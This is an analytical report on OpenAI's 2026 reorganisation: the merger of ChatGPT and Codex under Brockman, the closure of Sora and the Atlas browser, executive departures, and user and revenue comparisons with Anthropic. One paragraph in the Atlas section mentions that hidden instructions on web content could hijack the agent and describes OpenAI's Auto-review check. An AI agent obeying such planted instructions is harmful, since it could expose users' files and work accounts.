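OpenAI made Brockman its official head of product eight weeks after he took charge of its product overhaul. On 19 March, the day OpenAI confirmed its plan for a desktop super app, a spokesperson said he would temporarily oversee the overhaul and related organisational changes. Simo would lead the sales team as it prepared to market the app, Méndez and Dey of Reuters reported.

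On 3 April Simo told staff she was taking "several weeks" of medical leave. She had relapsed with postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition that can make the heart race when a person stands up. In a memo reviewed by Axios, she wrote that she had put off tests and new treatments since joining OpenAI to avoid missing a day of work, and had "pushed a little too far".

Brockman then took over the whole product organisation. Three executives divided the business side: Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, Sarah Friar, who ran finance, and Jason Kwon, who ran strategy. Dresser also took on most of the work of chief operating officer Brad Lightcap, who moved to special projects, including a possible joint venture with private equity firms to sell OpenAI's software to businesses. Chief marketing officer Kate Rouch stepped down to recover from cancer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI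 COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) described these moves as a major change in leadership before a possible stock market listing.

Brockman took over all of product in early April because of Simo's illness. Her illness was not the reason for the overhaul, which OpenAI had started two weeks earlier, while she was still at work.

### The memo and the four divisions

On Friday, 15 May, Brockman wrote to staff that OpenAI's product strategy for the year was to go all-in on agents. The company would therefore "merge ChatGPT and Codex into one unified agentic experience for all", according to the memo, which The Verge had seen. AI Nexus Daily's *OpenAI keeps shuffling its executives in bid to win AI agent battle* (2026) reproduces the opening of The Verge's report. AIChief's *OpenAI Reshuffles Leaders to Conquer AI Agent Race* summarises the report more fully and quotes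 Brockman as aiming to "bring agents to ChatGPT scale".

That was a long way off. Codex had just over 5 million weekly users by early June, according to the Financial Times, as reported in *OpenAI readies ‘superapp’ pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports* (Goria, 2026). ChatGPT's audience of more than 900 million was still about 180 times as large.

The memo made Brockman's interim role permanent and expanded it. The Next Web reported that he kept responsibility for AI infrastructure, including the Stargate data centre programme. He also took over what OpenAI called its "scaling" arm, which *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026) describes as almost the entire commercial operation. OpenAI set up four divisions under him.

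| Division | Head | Previous job at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Core product and platform | Thibault Sottiaux | Head of Codex |
| Enterprise and critical industries | Nick Turley | Head of ChatGPT |
| Consumer areas, including health, commerce and personal finance | Ashley Alexander | Vice-president of healthcare products |
| Core infrastructure, advertising, data science and growth | Vijaye Raji | Chief technology officer of applications |

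Sottiaux's division would build the shared product for consumers, companies and developers. Turley moved from ChatGPT to selling to companies. OpenAI gave the main product to the person who ran its coding agent, although far more people used ChatGPT. Raji's "core infrastructure" presumably meant the software systems behind the products, since Brockman kept the data centres.

The divisions also show that OpenAI was staying in the consumer market. Alexander's division included commerce, less than two months after OpenAI scaled back purchases in ChatGPT, and Raji's included advertising. The Next Web therefore overstated the cuts when it ended its report by saying that "everything else has been cut".

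### The super app, and why Codex became its base

The super app was first planned only for desktop computers, and the mobile version of ChatGPT would stay as it was, according to *OpenAI’s desktop superapp* (2026). Anthropic already sold a similar desktop app, which The Decoder pointed out contained the Claude chatbot, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. TechSpot reported that OpenAI was also planning to buy Astral, which makes tools for the programming language Python, to strengthen Codex.

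For *Inside OpenAI's super app plan*, Heath (2026) interviewed the leaders of Codex in the week OpenAI cancelled Sora. Sottiaux told him that within six months AI would change all office work as it had changed programming. Alexander Embiricos, the product lead for Codex, wanted to bring its agent to ChatGPT's users without making them choose a mode ("No modes for us"). ChatGPT's earlier agent mode had failed, so OpenAI had reason to avoid modes.

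Brockman explained the choice of Codex that spring in a podcast interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He described the Codex app as "two things in one": an agent that can write software, and a general harness that lets an agent use tools. A language model on its own only produces text, so the harness, the program around the model, supplies the files and messages it needs and carries out the actions its output calls for.

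The model and the harness work in a loop. A user might ask an agent to find the differences between two spreadsheets. The model outputs a request to open the files, and the harness opens them and returns their contents. The model may then write a short program to compare the columns. The harness runs it and returns either the result or an error message, which the model can use to correct its work. The loop continues until the task is finished or the model needs input from the user.

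Little in this loop is specific to software development. An agent that can write and run programs can also rename files, convert documents or control other applications, even if its user never sees the code. An OpenAI employee had told Kantrowitz about someone who asked Codex to help edit a video. Codex built an extension for Adobe Premiere, divided the footage into chapters and began the edit. Brockman said a member of OpenAI's communications team had connected Codex to email and the messaging service Slack to summarise feedback.

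OpenAI had built several slightly different harnesses for its products and was replacing them with one. Brockman considered this more important than the visible app, which he called the tip of an iceberg. With a shared harness, a single improvement to how agents handle files or remember earlier work could benefit every product. OpenAI could then add a small extension for finance or law, though he thought most users would not need one. The May structure fits this design, with one division building the common product and others adapting it for industries and personal use.

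Brockman acknowledged that Codex was still hard for non-programmers to use, because setting it up could produce errors that only a developer would understand. He thought removing such obstacles would be easier than making the agent capable, which OpenAI had already done.

Office work may also be harder to train for than he suggested. Software often comes with tests that show whether it works, so AI developers can automatically reward a model for writing correct programs. Brockman said in the same interview that developers had become very good at training models on tasks with measurable results, such as mathematics and programming, but that the quality of a poem was much harder to grade. A spreadsheet formula can be checked in much the same way as code, while judging whether a report emphasises the right facts is more like grading a poem. Codex's success with software is therefore good evidence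 for office tasks with results that are easy to check, but weak evidence for those that are harder to grade.

Evidence about actual use was also limited. The Decoder wrote in March that tasks other than coding were probably still a low single-digit percentage of what people did with Codex. In June OpenAI published data showing that use by non-developers had grown 137-fold and that 98 per cent of its own employees used Codex agents. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that every figure came from OpenAI. The growth looks dramatic partly because so few non-developers had used Codex before. The 98 per cent figure covers employees of an AI company, who have unusual skills and are strongly encouraged to use its products.

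Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI would release the super app in pieces and should complete it over "the next couple of months". By mid-May the company had not announced a date. It planned to extend Codex to other office tasks first, then add ChatGPT and Atlas. By early June the plan also covered ChatGPT's website and mobile app, which OpenAI would redesign to add coding tools, image generation and applications from partners such as Canva and Booking.com, according to the Financial Times. OpenAI merged Codex into its desktop app and retired Atlas in July, Platformer reported in *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*.

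### What had already ended by May

OpenAI dropped Sora before the May reorganisation, but several accounts could be read as saying it did so in May. The Next Web's opening summary mentions the product merger and "killing side projects" in one sentence, as if they happened together, though its full article places the cuts in the months since December. Goria writes that OpenAI sidelined its video product "to focus on the reorganization", which gives the right order but no date. A repost of TechCrunch's report, *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman takes charge of product strategy* (2026), states only that OpenAI had halted Sora and OpenAI for Science since Altman's "code red" at the end of 2025.

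OpenAI announced the end of Sora on Tuesday 24 March, Axios reported the next day. Later reports are consistent with that date. Heath recalled on 3 April that he had heard the news the week before, as he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters. When Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, left on 17 April, Bloomberg described the announcement as weeks old.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March | OpenAI confirms the super app and puts Brockman in temporary charge of the product overhaul |
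| 24 March | OpenAI announces the end of Sora |
| 3 April | Brockman takes over the product organisation during Simo's leave |
| 17 April | OpenAI breaks up its science group |
| 26 April | Closing date for the Sora app and website |
| 15 May | OpenAI makes Brockman's role official and combines the product teams |
| 24 September | Closing date for Sora's API |

The Sora app's closing date was 19 days before Brockman's memo. There is no evidence that OpenAI cancelled any product on 15 May. It ended the separate product organisations for ChatGPT, Codex and the API, but customers could still use all three, as well as Atlas.

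The reorganisation came too late to have caused the end of Sora. The super app plan might have contributed, because OpenAI confirmed it five days before the Sora announcement and was already trying to offer fewer products. But the company had originally intended to move video generation into ChatGPT, so consolidation alone did not require dropping video.

### Why OpenAI combined the products

Brockman told Kantrowitz that the top priorities were two applications, a personal assistant and an AI that could solve hard problems for its user. "We are not even going to have enough compute to fund those two things," he said. The Next Web shortened this remark and called the second application "the Codex line". Brockman's description in the transcript is broader, though Codex was OpenAI's main product of that kind.

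This is a good reason to have fewer products, but a weaker one for combining ChatGPT and Codex, because a chatbot reply needs the same computation whichever division runs the chatbot. The Next Web argued that the old structure had made the product teams compete for chips, engineers and attention, and a single head of core product could settle such disputes more easily. But the merger would probably increase OpenAI's total need for compute. Chung and colleagues found that long reasoning answers used about 25 times as much energy as ordinary chat replies. At that ratio, energy use would roughly double if 4 per cent of replies became reasoning answers. OpenAI's models may differ, but bringing agents to ChatGPT's audience would make the shortage worse unless the company obtained many more chips or made its agents more efficient.

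Brockman's second reason explains the merger better. He said the Sora models belonged to "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models behind ChatGPT and Codex, and that OpenAI would struggle to develop both. OpenAI kept image generation because ChatGPT's image generator is built on the GPT design. Improvements to a GPT model can help with conversation, code, speech and pictures, whereas work on Sora mostly improved video. ChatGPT and Codex already shared their underlying technology, so OpenAI could combine them without starting again. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on the GPT branch, Brockman replied, "absolutely, yes", and said the field required such bets.

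His argument also gives a reason for ending Sora that OpenAI left out of its first statement. But he made it after the decision, when asked why the company had abandoned video, and OpenAI already knew the technologies were different when it launched the Sora app. The chip shortage and the cost of a new video model better explain the timing.

Reporters most often cited competition as the motive. Brockman admitted that OpenAI had fallen behind in making its coding models useful in practice. They did very well in programming contests but had little exposure to the large, messy codebases that companies maintain. He said a team had worked seriously on this since about mid-2025 and that OpenAI had caught up, because people who compared the products directly tended to prefer OpenAI's, but he gave no figures. OpenAI was also planning a product with much the same parts as Anthropic's combined desktop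 app, which is stronger evidence that competition influenced the merger.

Besides Anthropic, OpenAI was competing with Cursor and Google. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had reached $2 billion in annualised revenue and was negotiating to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, The Next Web reported. Google was about to hold its annual developer conference, with coding agents and Gemini among the main subjects. Two years earlier, OpenAI had presented a new model, GPT-4o, the day before that conference. The Next Web contrasted that launch with this year's reorganisation. OpenAI had been working on the changes for weeks, and an internal memo would have been an odd way to draw attention from the conference, though the timing may have been deliberate.

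The planned share sale is harder to assess. The Next Web wrote that institutional investors would understand one platform more easily than a collection of apps, and that OpenAI could present its revenue more clearly. AIChief's summary of The Verge's report also linked the changes to investors' demands for profit. EMARKETER's *OpenAI consolidates product teams around all-in-one AI experiences* suggested that missed financial and user targets might have hurried the company. It also reported that Anthropic was choosing investors for a funding round that would value it at $900 billion, above OpenAI's $852 billion.

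OpenAI had a clear interest in looking more like a business supplier. According to the Financial Times, its 2 million business customers provided about 40 per cent of revenue, a share that could reach half by the end of the year. A product that served both office workers and the general public might help it reach that level. But these accounts mostly infer the motive from the timing. Current and former employees gave the Financial Times a different reason for the strategy, a belief that agents would replace chatbots that only answer questions.

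In May reporters expected OpenAI to list its shares in the fourth quarter of 2026, but by August the company was aiming for 2027, according to Parekh. It had released its merged app in July anyway. The planned listing probably made simplifying the products more attractive and more urgent, but OpenAI had technical and competitive reasons to combine ChatGPT and Codex regardless.

### Repeated reshuffles, and one person in several jobs

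Field called the May announcement "yet another reorganization" in *OpenAI reorganizes product teams under Greg Brockman to focus on AI agents*. OpenAI had changed who was responsible for its products three times in eight weeks. Such changes can slow a company down, because staff have to learn who decides what and new managers may reopen old decisions. All three changes moved responsibility towards Brockman and kept the plan for a super app, so they were less erratic than they might seem. However, Turley and Sottiaux were given new jobs in the middle of the work.

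The Next Web questioned whether one person could run both product strategy and infrastructure for a company of this size. Altman had also put Brockman in charge of security in March. Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit took up more of Brockman's attention, since a diary entry he wrote in 2017 was important evidence. EMARKETER noted that the suit's dismissal had since given OpenAI's leaders more time for the company. The Next Web took the double appointment to mean that OpenAI's board trusted nobody else with the work, but cited no board member.

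OpenAI told TechCrunch that Simo had worked with Brockman on the changes while on leave, and that the company had already been discussing a single platform with one core product team. The Next Web reported that OpenAI expected her to return. These statements countered the suspicion that Brockman had changed course in her absence, but did not cover how he would divide his time.

Instead of coming back, Simo left in July but remained an adviser. PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reported that Brockman would continue to oversee the ChatGPT business. Dresser left in August after less than a year as chief revenue officer, the same week Lightcap announced his departure. OpenAI replaced Dresser with Dali Rajic, the former president of the cybersecurity company Wiz.

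At a meeting with reporters in July, Brockman said he had been "very focused" on compute and on building models the year before, and was now concentrating on what he called the "compute-powered economy", according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). His remark suggests that he was giving more of his time to products and customers, but it does not show who had taken over the daily work on infrastructure. One unnamed source told Axios that he was meeting more customers and teams than ever. Another said the departing executives had performed poorly and should have been removed sooner. Both accounts favour Brockman, and Axios did not report the departing executives' views.

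Parekh reports that when CNBC asked Brockman about the turnover, he answered, "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant," and described OpenAI's different periods under different leaders as a strength. Parekh largely agreed and saw a research laboratory becoming an ordinary operating company, but found so many exits in so short a time unusual. Brockman's answer is fair about the company's direction. But when Simo fell ill in April, OpenAI had Brockman, a co-founder, ready to take over her products. By August, it had also put him in charge of most of the business, and several of the people who might have stood in for him had left.

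## June to December 2026: the merged app, the end of Atlas and talks over Sora

OpenAI merged Codex into the ChatGPT app eight weeks after it combined its product teams under Brockman. On 2 June it had announced that the merger would happen "in the next few weeks", according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog that warned readers the two were still separate. The same day OpenAI released six Codex plugins for particular job roles, so it was adapting the coding agent to other office work before the merger. Later in June, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s new ‘super app’ boss hopes to persuade users*, wrote that Thibault Sottiaux, the former head of Codex, had to convince both users and potential investors that the company offered much more than chat.

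### Chat, Work and Codex in one app

OpenAI released the merged desktop app on 9 July, along with a new model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an app with three parts: Chat for conversation, Codex for software development, and a new agent called ChatGPT Work for other office tasks. Everyone with a Windows or Mac computer could use all three, even on the free plan.

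ChatGPT Work applies Codex's technology to jobs that do not involve programming. For example, a user might ask it to turn customer research into an advertising campaign. The agent divides the job into steps, collects material from the user's files and programs, writes a brief, makes the advertisements from it, and adapts them for different countries. This can take hours, during which the user can watch, answer the agent's questions, redirect it and approve important actions.

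The agent uses plugins to connect to services such as Slack, Google Drive, Salesforce and email. Its Scheduled Tasks feature can repeat a job every week or start one when something happens, such as when an email arrives with new figures for a presentation. On a desktop computer, the agent can also open local files, browse the web, and click and type in other applications in the background. Sites, a feature OpenAI released as a public test, turns the results into a small website for colleagues, such as a project tracker. These features follow the shared-harness design Brockman had explained in the spring.

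On the desktop, the existing Codex app became the new ChatGPT app through a regular update, and OpenAI renamed the old ChatGPT app ChatGPT Classic. Codex kept its own section in the new app, with new features for reviewing code changes and working on projects that span several repositories. Developers could set the app to open to Codex and keep the Codex logo as its icon.

The merger was less complete on the web and on phones. Work reached Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers there on the first day, and OpenAI promised it to Plus and Business subscribers within days. Free users could get it only in the desktop app. The API remained a separate service.

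The new app also fell short of the agent without modes that OpenAI had aimed for in the spring. It could pick a suitable plugin by itself, but users still had to choose between Chat, Work and Codex. OpenAI called the release a first step.

Work uses up a subscriber's allowance as Codex does, and complicated tasks use more of it than simple ones. Administrators at large customers can set spending limits and approve extra credits. OpenAI had given away large numbers of Sora videos before it found a way to charge for them. With Work, it could limit and charge for heavy use from the start, which mattered because agents need much more computation than ordinary chat.

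Most of the early praise for Work came from OpenAI. It quoted Angela Ferrante, a marketing executive at the software company Zapier, who had used Work to review thousands of sales leads a month and find where her colleagues had failed to follow them up. She said this revealed "seven figures in potential sales", which may not all become actual sales. OpenAI also reported that its finance team now closed the monthly accounts in hours instead of days, but did not say how many errors the agent made or how long people spent checking its work.

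OpenAI added that more than a million of Codex's five million weekly users, about a fifth, were using it for work outside software development. In March, The Decoder had estimated that such work made up a low single-digit percentage of Codex use. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI counted users and The Decoder estimated their activity. A programmer who occasionally asks Codex to tidy a spreadsheet could be one of the million. Neither figure measures how people received the merged app, which had only just come out.

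It is harder to tell what developers thought. OpenAI seems to have expected some of them to miss having their own app, since it let them keep Codex's icon and opening screen. In August Microsoft began merging the consumer and business versions of its Copilot assistant into its own planned super app, according to the newsletter containing Lazarus's *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures* (2026). Microsoft dropped several consumer features in the process, including podcasts and group chats. Anthropic was already selling a combined app, so OpenAI's new design was becoming the usual one and could do little to set ChatGPT apart.

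### Atlas becomes a feature

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would retire Atlas, the browser it had launched the previous October. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users about 30 days' notice and set the browser's last day as 9 August, less than ten months after its launch.

OpenAI split Atlas's functions between the new desktop app and an extension for Google Chrome. Android Authority reported that the desktop app's browser would have multiple tabs, a password manager and automatic form-filling, and that Work could also use a browser running on remote computers.

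| What people did in Atlas | Where OpenAI moved it |
|---|---|
| Browse the web | Browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app |
| Ask questions about the page on screen | ChatGPT sidebar in Chrome |
| Have an agent carry out tasks on websites | ChatGPT Work and Codex |
| Keep bookmarks | Another browser, after the user exports them |

People who had used Atlas as their everyday browser had to move some of their data themselves. They could export bookmarks to a file, but OpenAI warned that open tabs and browsing history would not transfer. Their ChatGPT conversations were unaffected because OpenAI stored them separately.

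OpenAI presented the closure as the next stage of the same work. James Sun, who announced it on X for the company, thanked the users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser" and said the new features drew on what OpenAI had learned from them. According to the help page, OpenAI shut Atlas down completely because browsers need constant security maintenance and it did not want people to stay on one that might stop receiving updates.

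Some commentators saw Atlas as another failed product. A Bluesky user listed it among OpenAI's "dead" projects, along with Sora, adult mode, a data-centre expansion in Abilene and the company's stock market listing. Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) objected that Atlas did not belong on the list, and agreed with the TechCrunch reporter Rebecca Bellan that OpenAI had decided "the browser is a feature, not the destination". The summary of The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) described OpenAI as cutting side projects to chase Anthropic, but the article itself called the closure more of a reshuffle than a retreat from browsing.

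Engadget's account fits the record better. OpenAI had planned since March to put Atlas into the super app, and in July it discontinued the separate browser and moved most of its features into ChatGPT. By contrast, it had withdrawn Sora without moving video generation anywhere else.

Still, by ending Atlas, OpenAI gave up competing with Chrome to be the place where people start online. Many of its users will now use ChatGPT in a Chrome sidebar, where, as Engadget pointed out, it competes directly with Google's Gemini. The extension can reach far more people than a new browser could, but Google controls Chrome and decides what extensions may do.

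OpenAI had acknowledged when it launched Atlas that hidden instructions could hijack the agent, and the merged app carries the same risk. In the new app, the agent may also have access to local files, work accounts and other programs. OpenAI added Auto-review, which uses its most advanced models to check important actions involving connected services before the agent takes them. OpenAI said the review helps prevent unauthorised sharing of sensitive information. Employers can also restrict which websites and tools the agent uses.

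### The July and August departures

Simo announced on 9 July, the day the merged app came out, that she was stepping down. She had proposed the app in March but had been on medical leave for most of its development.

According to a CNBC report relayed by PYMNTS, OpenAI did not plan to replace Simo, and Brockman was the company's new second-in-command. Bloomberg, citing Simo's memo to staff, reported that Brockman would share her responsibilities with Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Both reports can be true, since Brockman kept the products and the other two had been handling parts of the business side since April. Bloomberg did not list Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, and five weeks later she was leaving too.

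The departures of Simo, Dresser and Brad Lightcap had little in common. Simo left because of a chronic illness. Lightcap had been chief operating officer for four years, but Dresser had already taken over most of that job in April, so his exit affected daily operations less than one might expect from his former title. Dresser's departure mattered more, because she ran sales while OpenAI was trying to win business customers from Anthropic, and she had been there for less than a year.

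Brockman had told CNBC that having different leaders in different periods was a strength for OpenAI. He applied the same idea to Dresser when OpenAI announced her successor, Dali Rajic. Dresser, he wrote, had led the sales organisation through "a formative period", and Rajic would turn what the company had learned into "repeatable execution". This makes some sense, because a young sales team has to find out what customers want and how to charge for it, then needs routines as it grows to hundreds of people. But less than a year is a very short period, and a company can say much the same about almost any executive it replaces. OpenAI was also still building the team, with help from an outside firm, RPT Partners.

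An unnamed source complained to Axios about poor performance, but that cannot account for Simo's illness, and Axios reported the complaint before Lightcap and Dresser left. Lazarus pointed instead to OpenAI's preparations to sell shares and its growing competition with Anthropic. Investors would have reason to ask about the turnover whatever caused it. By mid-August, OpenAI had lost its heads of applications, operations and sales within about five weeks, and it had chosen not to put anyone between Brockman and the heads of the product divisions.

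### Sora's last customers

"I made myself get addicted to TikTok," Altman said on the podcast *Relentless* in July, because he wanted to understand the app while OpenAI was building Sora, its own video network. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he deleted the app after spending three hours on it one Saturday. The article's full headline adds that OpenAI killed Sora "for the same reason", but its summary gives Sora's use of compute as the reason.

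The summary is more convincing, because Altman was describing something that happened during Sora's development, and he released the app anyway. He had promised to judge Sora's effect on its users after six months. OpenAI announced the closure just before that period ended, but did not mention the promised assessment.

Developers could go on using the Sora model through the API until 24 September. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave that date for its Videos API and for every version of Sora 2 and Sora 2 Pro. OpenAI listed a replacement for every other model then awaiting shutdown but none for Sora, so developers who needed video had to look outside OpenAI. In November the page no longer included Sora among upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with the API having closed on time, and OpenAI still listed no video model as a recommended replacement.

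The API probably outlasted the app by five months because OpenAI promises developers, in the same documentation, at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. It gave Sora's developers exactly six months. App users had no such guarantee and got about a month. OpenAI had closed the app to free up chips, but it had to keep some of them running Sora until September. The API presumably needed far fewer than the free app had.

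OpenAI was also simplifying the rest of its developer platform. On 7 May it stopped letting new customers fine-tune its models (train them further on their own examples). On 3 June, a day after it announced that Codex would join ChatGPT, it told developers that it would close three more products on 30 November: Agent Builder, a system for testing models called Evals, and a way of storing reusable prompts. OpenAI directed users of Agent Builder to its programming tools for agents or to the agents inside ChatGPT, and users of Evals to another testing tool, Promptfoo.

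These closures suggest that OpenAI's consolidation extended beyond the consumer projects reporters usually listed. They also fit its stated strategy more closely than some of the better-known cuts, because the company was replacing several ways of building agents with fewer.

### Talks to revive Sora

When OpenAI shuts down a model, it stops accepting requests for it through the standard API but does not have to delete the model. In October, the company was discussing what else to do with Sora.

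Bill Peebles, who led Sora until April, was starting a video company with Jeffrey Katzenberg, co-founder of the film studio DreamWorks, and Sujay Jaswa, a former chief financial officer of the file-storage company Dropbox. In September The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that they planned to train their own video models, hoped to win over film-makers, and were talking to investors.

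On 12 October The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported a possible shortcut. OpenAI was negotiating to let the start-up take Sora, adapt it and sell software or other services based on it. In return OpenAI would receive shares in the new company. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, says that people familiar with the talks did not disclose the size of the stake and that neither company had commented publicly. (It also dates OpenAI's decision to abandon Sora to May, the same mistake that appears in other short accounts.)

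The two sides had not settled whether the start-up would get Sora's weights, the numbers a model learns during training that determine what it produces from a given prompt. An ordinary API customer never receives the weights. It sends a prompt to OpenAI's computers and gets a video back, so it cannot change the model, and it loses access if OpenAI ends the service.

A company with the weights and the software to run them can operate the model on its own chips. It can train the model further on film footage, so that it follows camera directions more closely or keeps a character's face the same from shot to shot. It can also try to make the model faster, for example by having it remove the noise from a clip in fewer steps. A licence might limit what the company may do, but OpenAI could not switch the model off remotely.

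That is why AI developers usually guard their weights closely. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without paying and may be able to remove its safeguards, which matters for a model that can make convincing videos of real people. 智东西 thought OpenAI might still share Sora's weights with Peebles because he already knew how the model worked and had been trained. Sharing them would therefore be less likely to reveal secrets to him, but his company could still leak them.

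OpenAI could instead keep the weights and run a customised version of Sora for the start-up. It would stay in control but have to use its own chips, and it had closed Sora mainly because it was short of chips. If the start-up ran the model on chips it rented itself, OpenAI could profit from Sora without giving up capacity for Codex or ChatGPT. Such a deal would be consistent with its decision in March, when Friar told CNBC that dropping Sora was "not a 'never'", as The Decoder reported.

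Using an existing model would save the start-up the cost of training one from scratch, which had been too high even for OpenAI. But Sora 2 Pro was already well behind its competitors in March, and by October it was a year old. Peebles would have to improve it considerably to win over professional film-makers, who can easily compare it with other models. He would also be selling to an industry that had objected to how Sora used its characters. However, Sora's failure as a free social network is only weak evidence about whether film studios would pay for a more controllable version.

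No agreement appears to have become public by early December. A later newsletter, The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off*, said Katzenberg and Peebles were still preparing to launch their company. It described "a quiet renaissance" in AI video, with investors now valuing the film start-up Utopai at more than $1 billion.

According to 智东西, The Information also reported that OpenAI had restarted its robotics project, kept developing its costly personal device, and hired a co-founder of Patreon, the service through which fans pay artists and writers, to run a new department for "creator products". 智东西 saw these moves as a return to side projects. Only the creator department comes close to reversing one of the spring cuts, since Sora had been OpenAI's most prominent product for people who make things to share online. OpenAI had never cancelled the device, and it had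 said in March that the Sora researchers would work on robotics.

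## Whether OpenAI gained ground on Google and Anthropic

OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, after growing by 18 per cent in the second. 吕 (2026) reported in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* that on 4 November Greg Brockman called the first half of the year hard. By then OpenAI was growing about as fast as Anthropic but was still well behind it. Its progress against Google is harder to judge, because most of the evidence is OpenAI's own user counts.

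### Users of Codex and ChatGPT

Codex had about 600,000 weekly users at the start of the year, according to 虎嗅's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026). Thibault Sottiaux, who ran Codex, put the number at under a million for February, according to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. The June count comes from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Figures for the later months appear in 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), 虎嗅's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) and 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), the last of which summarises a history of Codex by Dan Shipper of the media company Every.

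| Date in 2026 | Users | Products counted | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | About 600,000 | Codex | 虎嗅 |
| February | Under 1 million | Codex | Sottiaux |
| 4 March | 1.6 million | Codex | OpenAI, reported by Kahn |
| Mid-March | Over 2 million | Codex | Simo |
| 2 June | Over 5 million | Codex | OpenAI |
| 12 July | 6 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Sottiaux |
| 16 July | Over 9 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Sottiaux |
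| 21 August | 20 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Sottiaux; internal data seen by CNBC |
| Mid-October | Over 40 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 机器之心 |

The eightfold increase between June and October is not like-for-like because OpenAI changed which users it counted. It counted Codex users until June, then in July added users of ChatGPT Work, which was free to try in the desktop app. 字母榜 objected that month that OpenAI had not defined "active" or disclosed how many of these people were existing ChatGPT users opening a new feature for the first time. OpenAI also gave customers extra usage for free by resetting their allowances each time it passed another million users and suspending the five-hour usage limit on its Plus, Business and Pro plans.

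TickerTrends, a data-tracking service quoted by 虎嗅, estimated slower growth for Codex than OpenAI's figures suggested. It put Codex's growth at 20.8 per cent in the four weeks to 10 August, whereas OpenAI's combined count had already risen from 7 million to more than 10 million by the end of July. But TickerTrends estimated that Claude Code grew by only 5.2 per cent over the same four weeks, so Codex was gaining on it by this measure too. Claude Code's growth had slowed after its annualised revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February to more than $14 billion in June.

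ChatGPT's audience also grew faster in the second half of the year. It had more than 900 million weekly users at the end of February, and OpenAI announced at the end of July that it had passed a billion (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). OpenAI had meant to reach that number by the end of 2025 (Hess, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, 2026). On 2 November Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users and had added 200 million of them in two months (IT之家, *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据*, 2026).

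OpenAI told reporters in early December that ChatGPT had over 100 million paying users, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In February, it had reported just over 50 million consumer subscribers. If the two counts cover the same plans, the share of users who paid rose from under 6 per cent to about 8 per cent, which slightly weakens Evans's point that few users paid.

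None of this shows that ChatGPT took users from Gemini. ChatGPT had lost share in the year to May without losing visits, and people can use both chatbots. Its market share could therefore have risen, fallen or stayed the same since February even though its users grew by a third, depending on how fast Google grew. The right comparison would be between Similarweb's spring and autumn shares, calculated in the same way.

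### Revenue

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives quarterly figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI does not publish accounts, so its figures come from people familiar with an investor call on 10 November and from documents that the Wall Street Journal saw. Anthropic's come from the prospectus for its planned share sale. In the table, OpenAI's first-quarter revenue is calculated from its 18 per cent growth in the second quarter, and Anthropic's is its half-year total minus its second-quarter revenue.

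| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's revenue per dollar of Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | About $5.7 billion | About $4.7 billion | $1.21 |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $0.58 |
| Third | $10 billion | $17.0 billion | $0.59 |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter, the first full quarter after OpenAI closed Sora. In the third quarter, Anthropic's growth slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent, and it no longer grew faster than OpenAI. OpenAI stopped losing ground in relative terms but recovered almost none. The gap in dollars still widened, from $4.9 billion to $7 billion, because Anthropic was growing from a larger base.

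The table overstates Anthropic's lead because the companies count some sales differently. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearly $70 billion. Nine days later, she explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that this figure followed Anthropic's method, at investors' request, and that OpenAI's own method gave $50 billion. If the same proportion held throughout the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue for the quarter would be about $14 billion by Anthropic's method, or 83% of Anthropic's.

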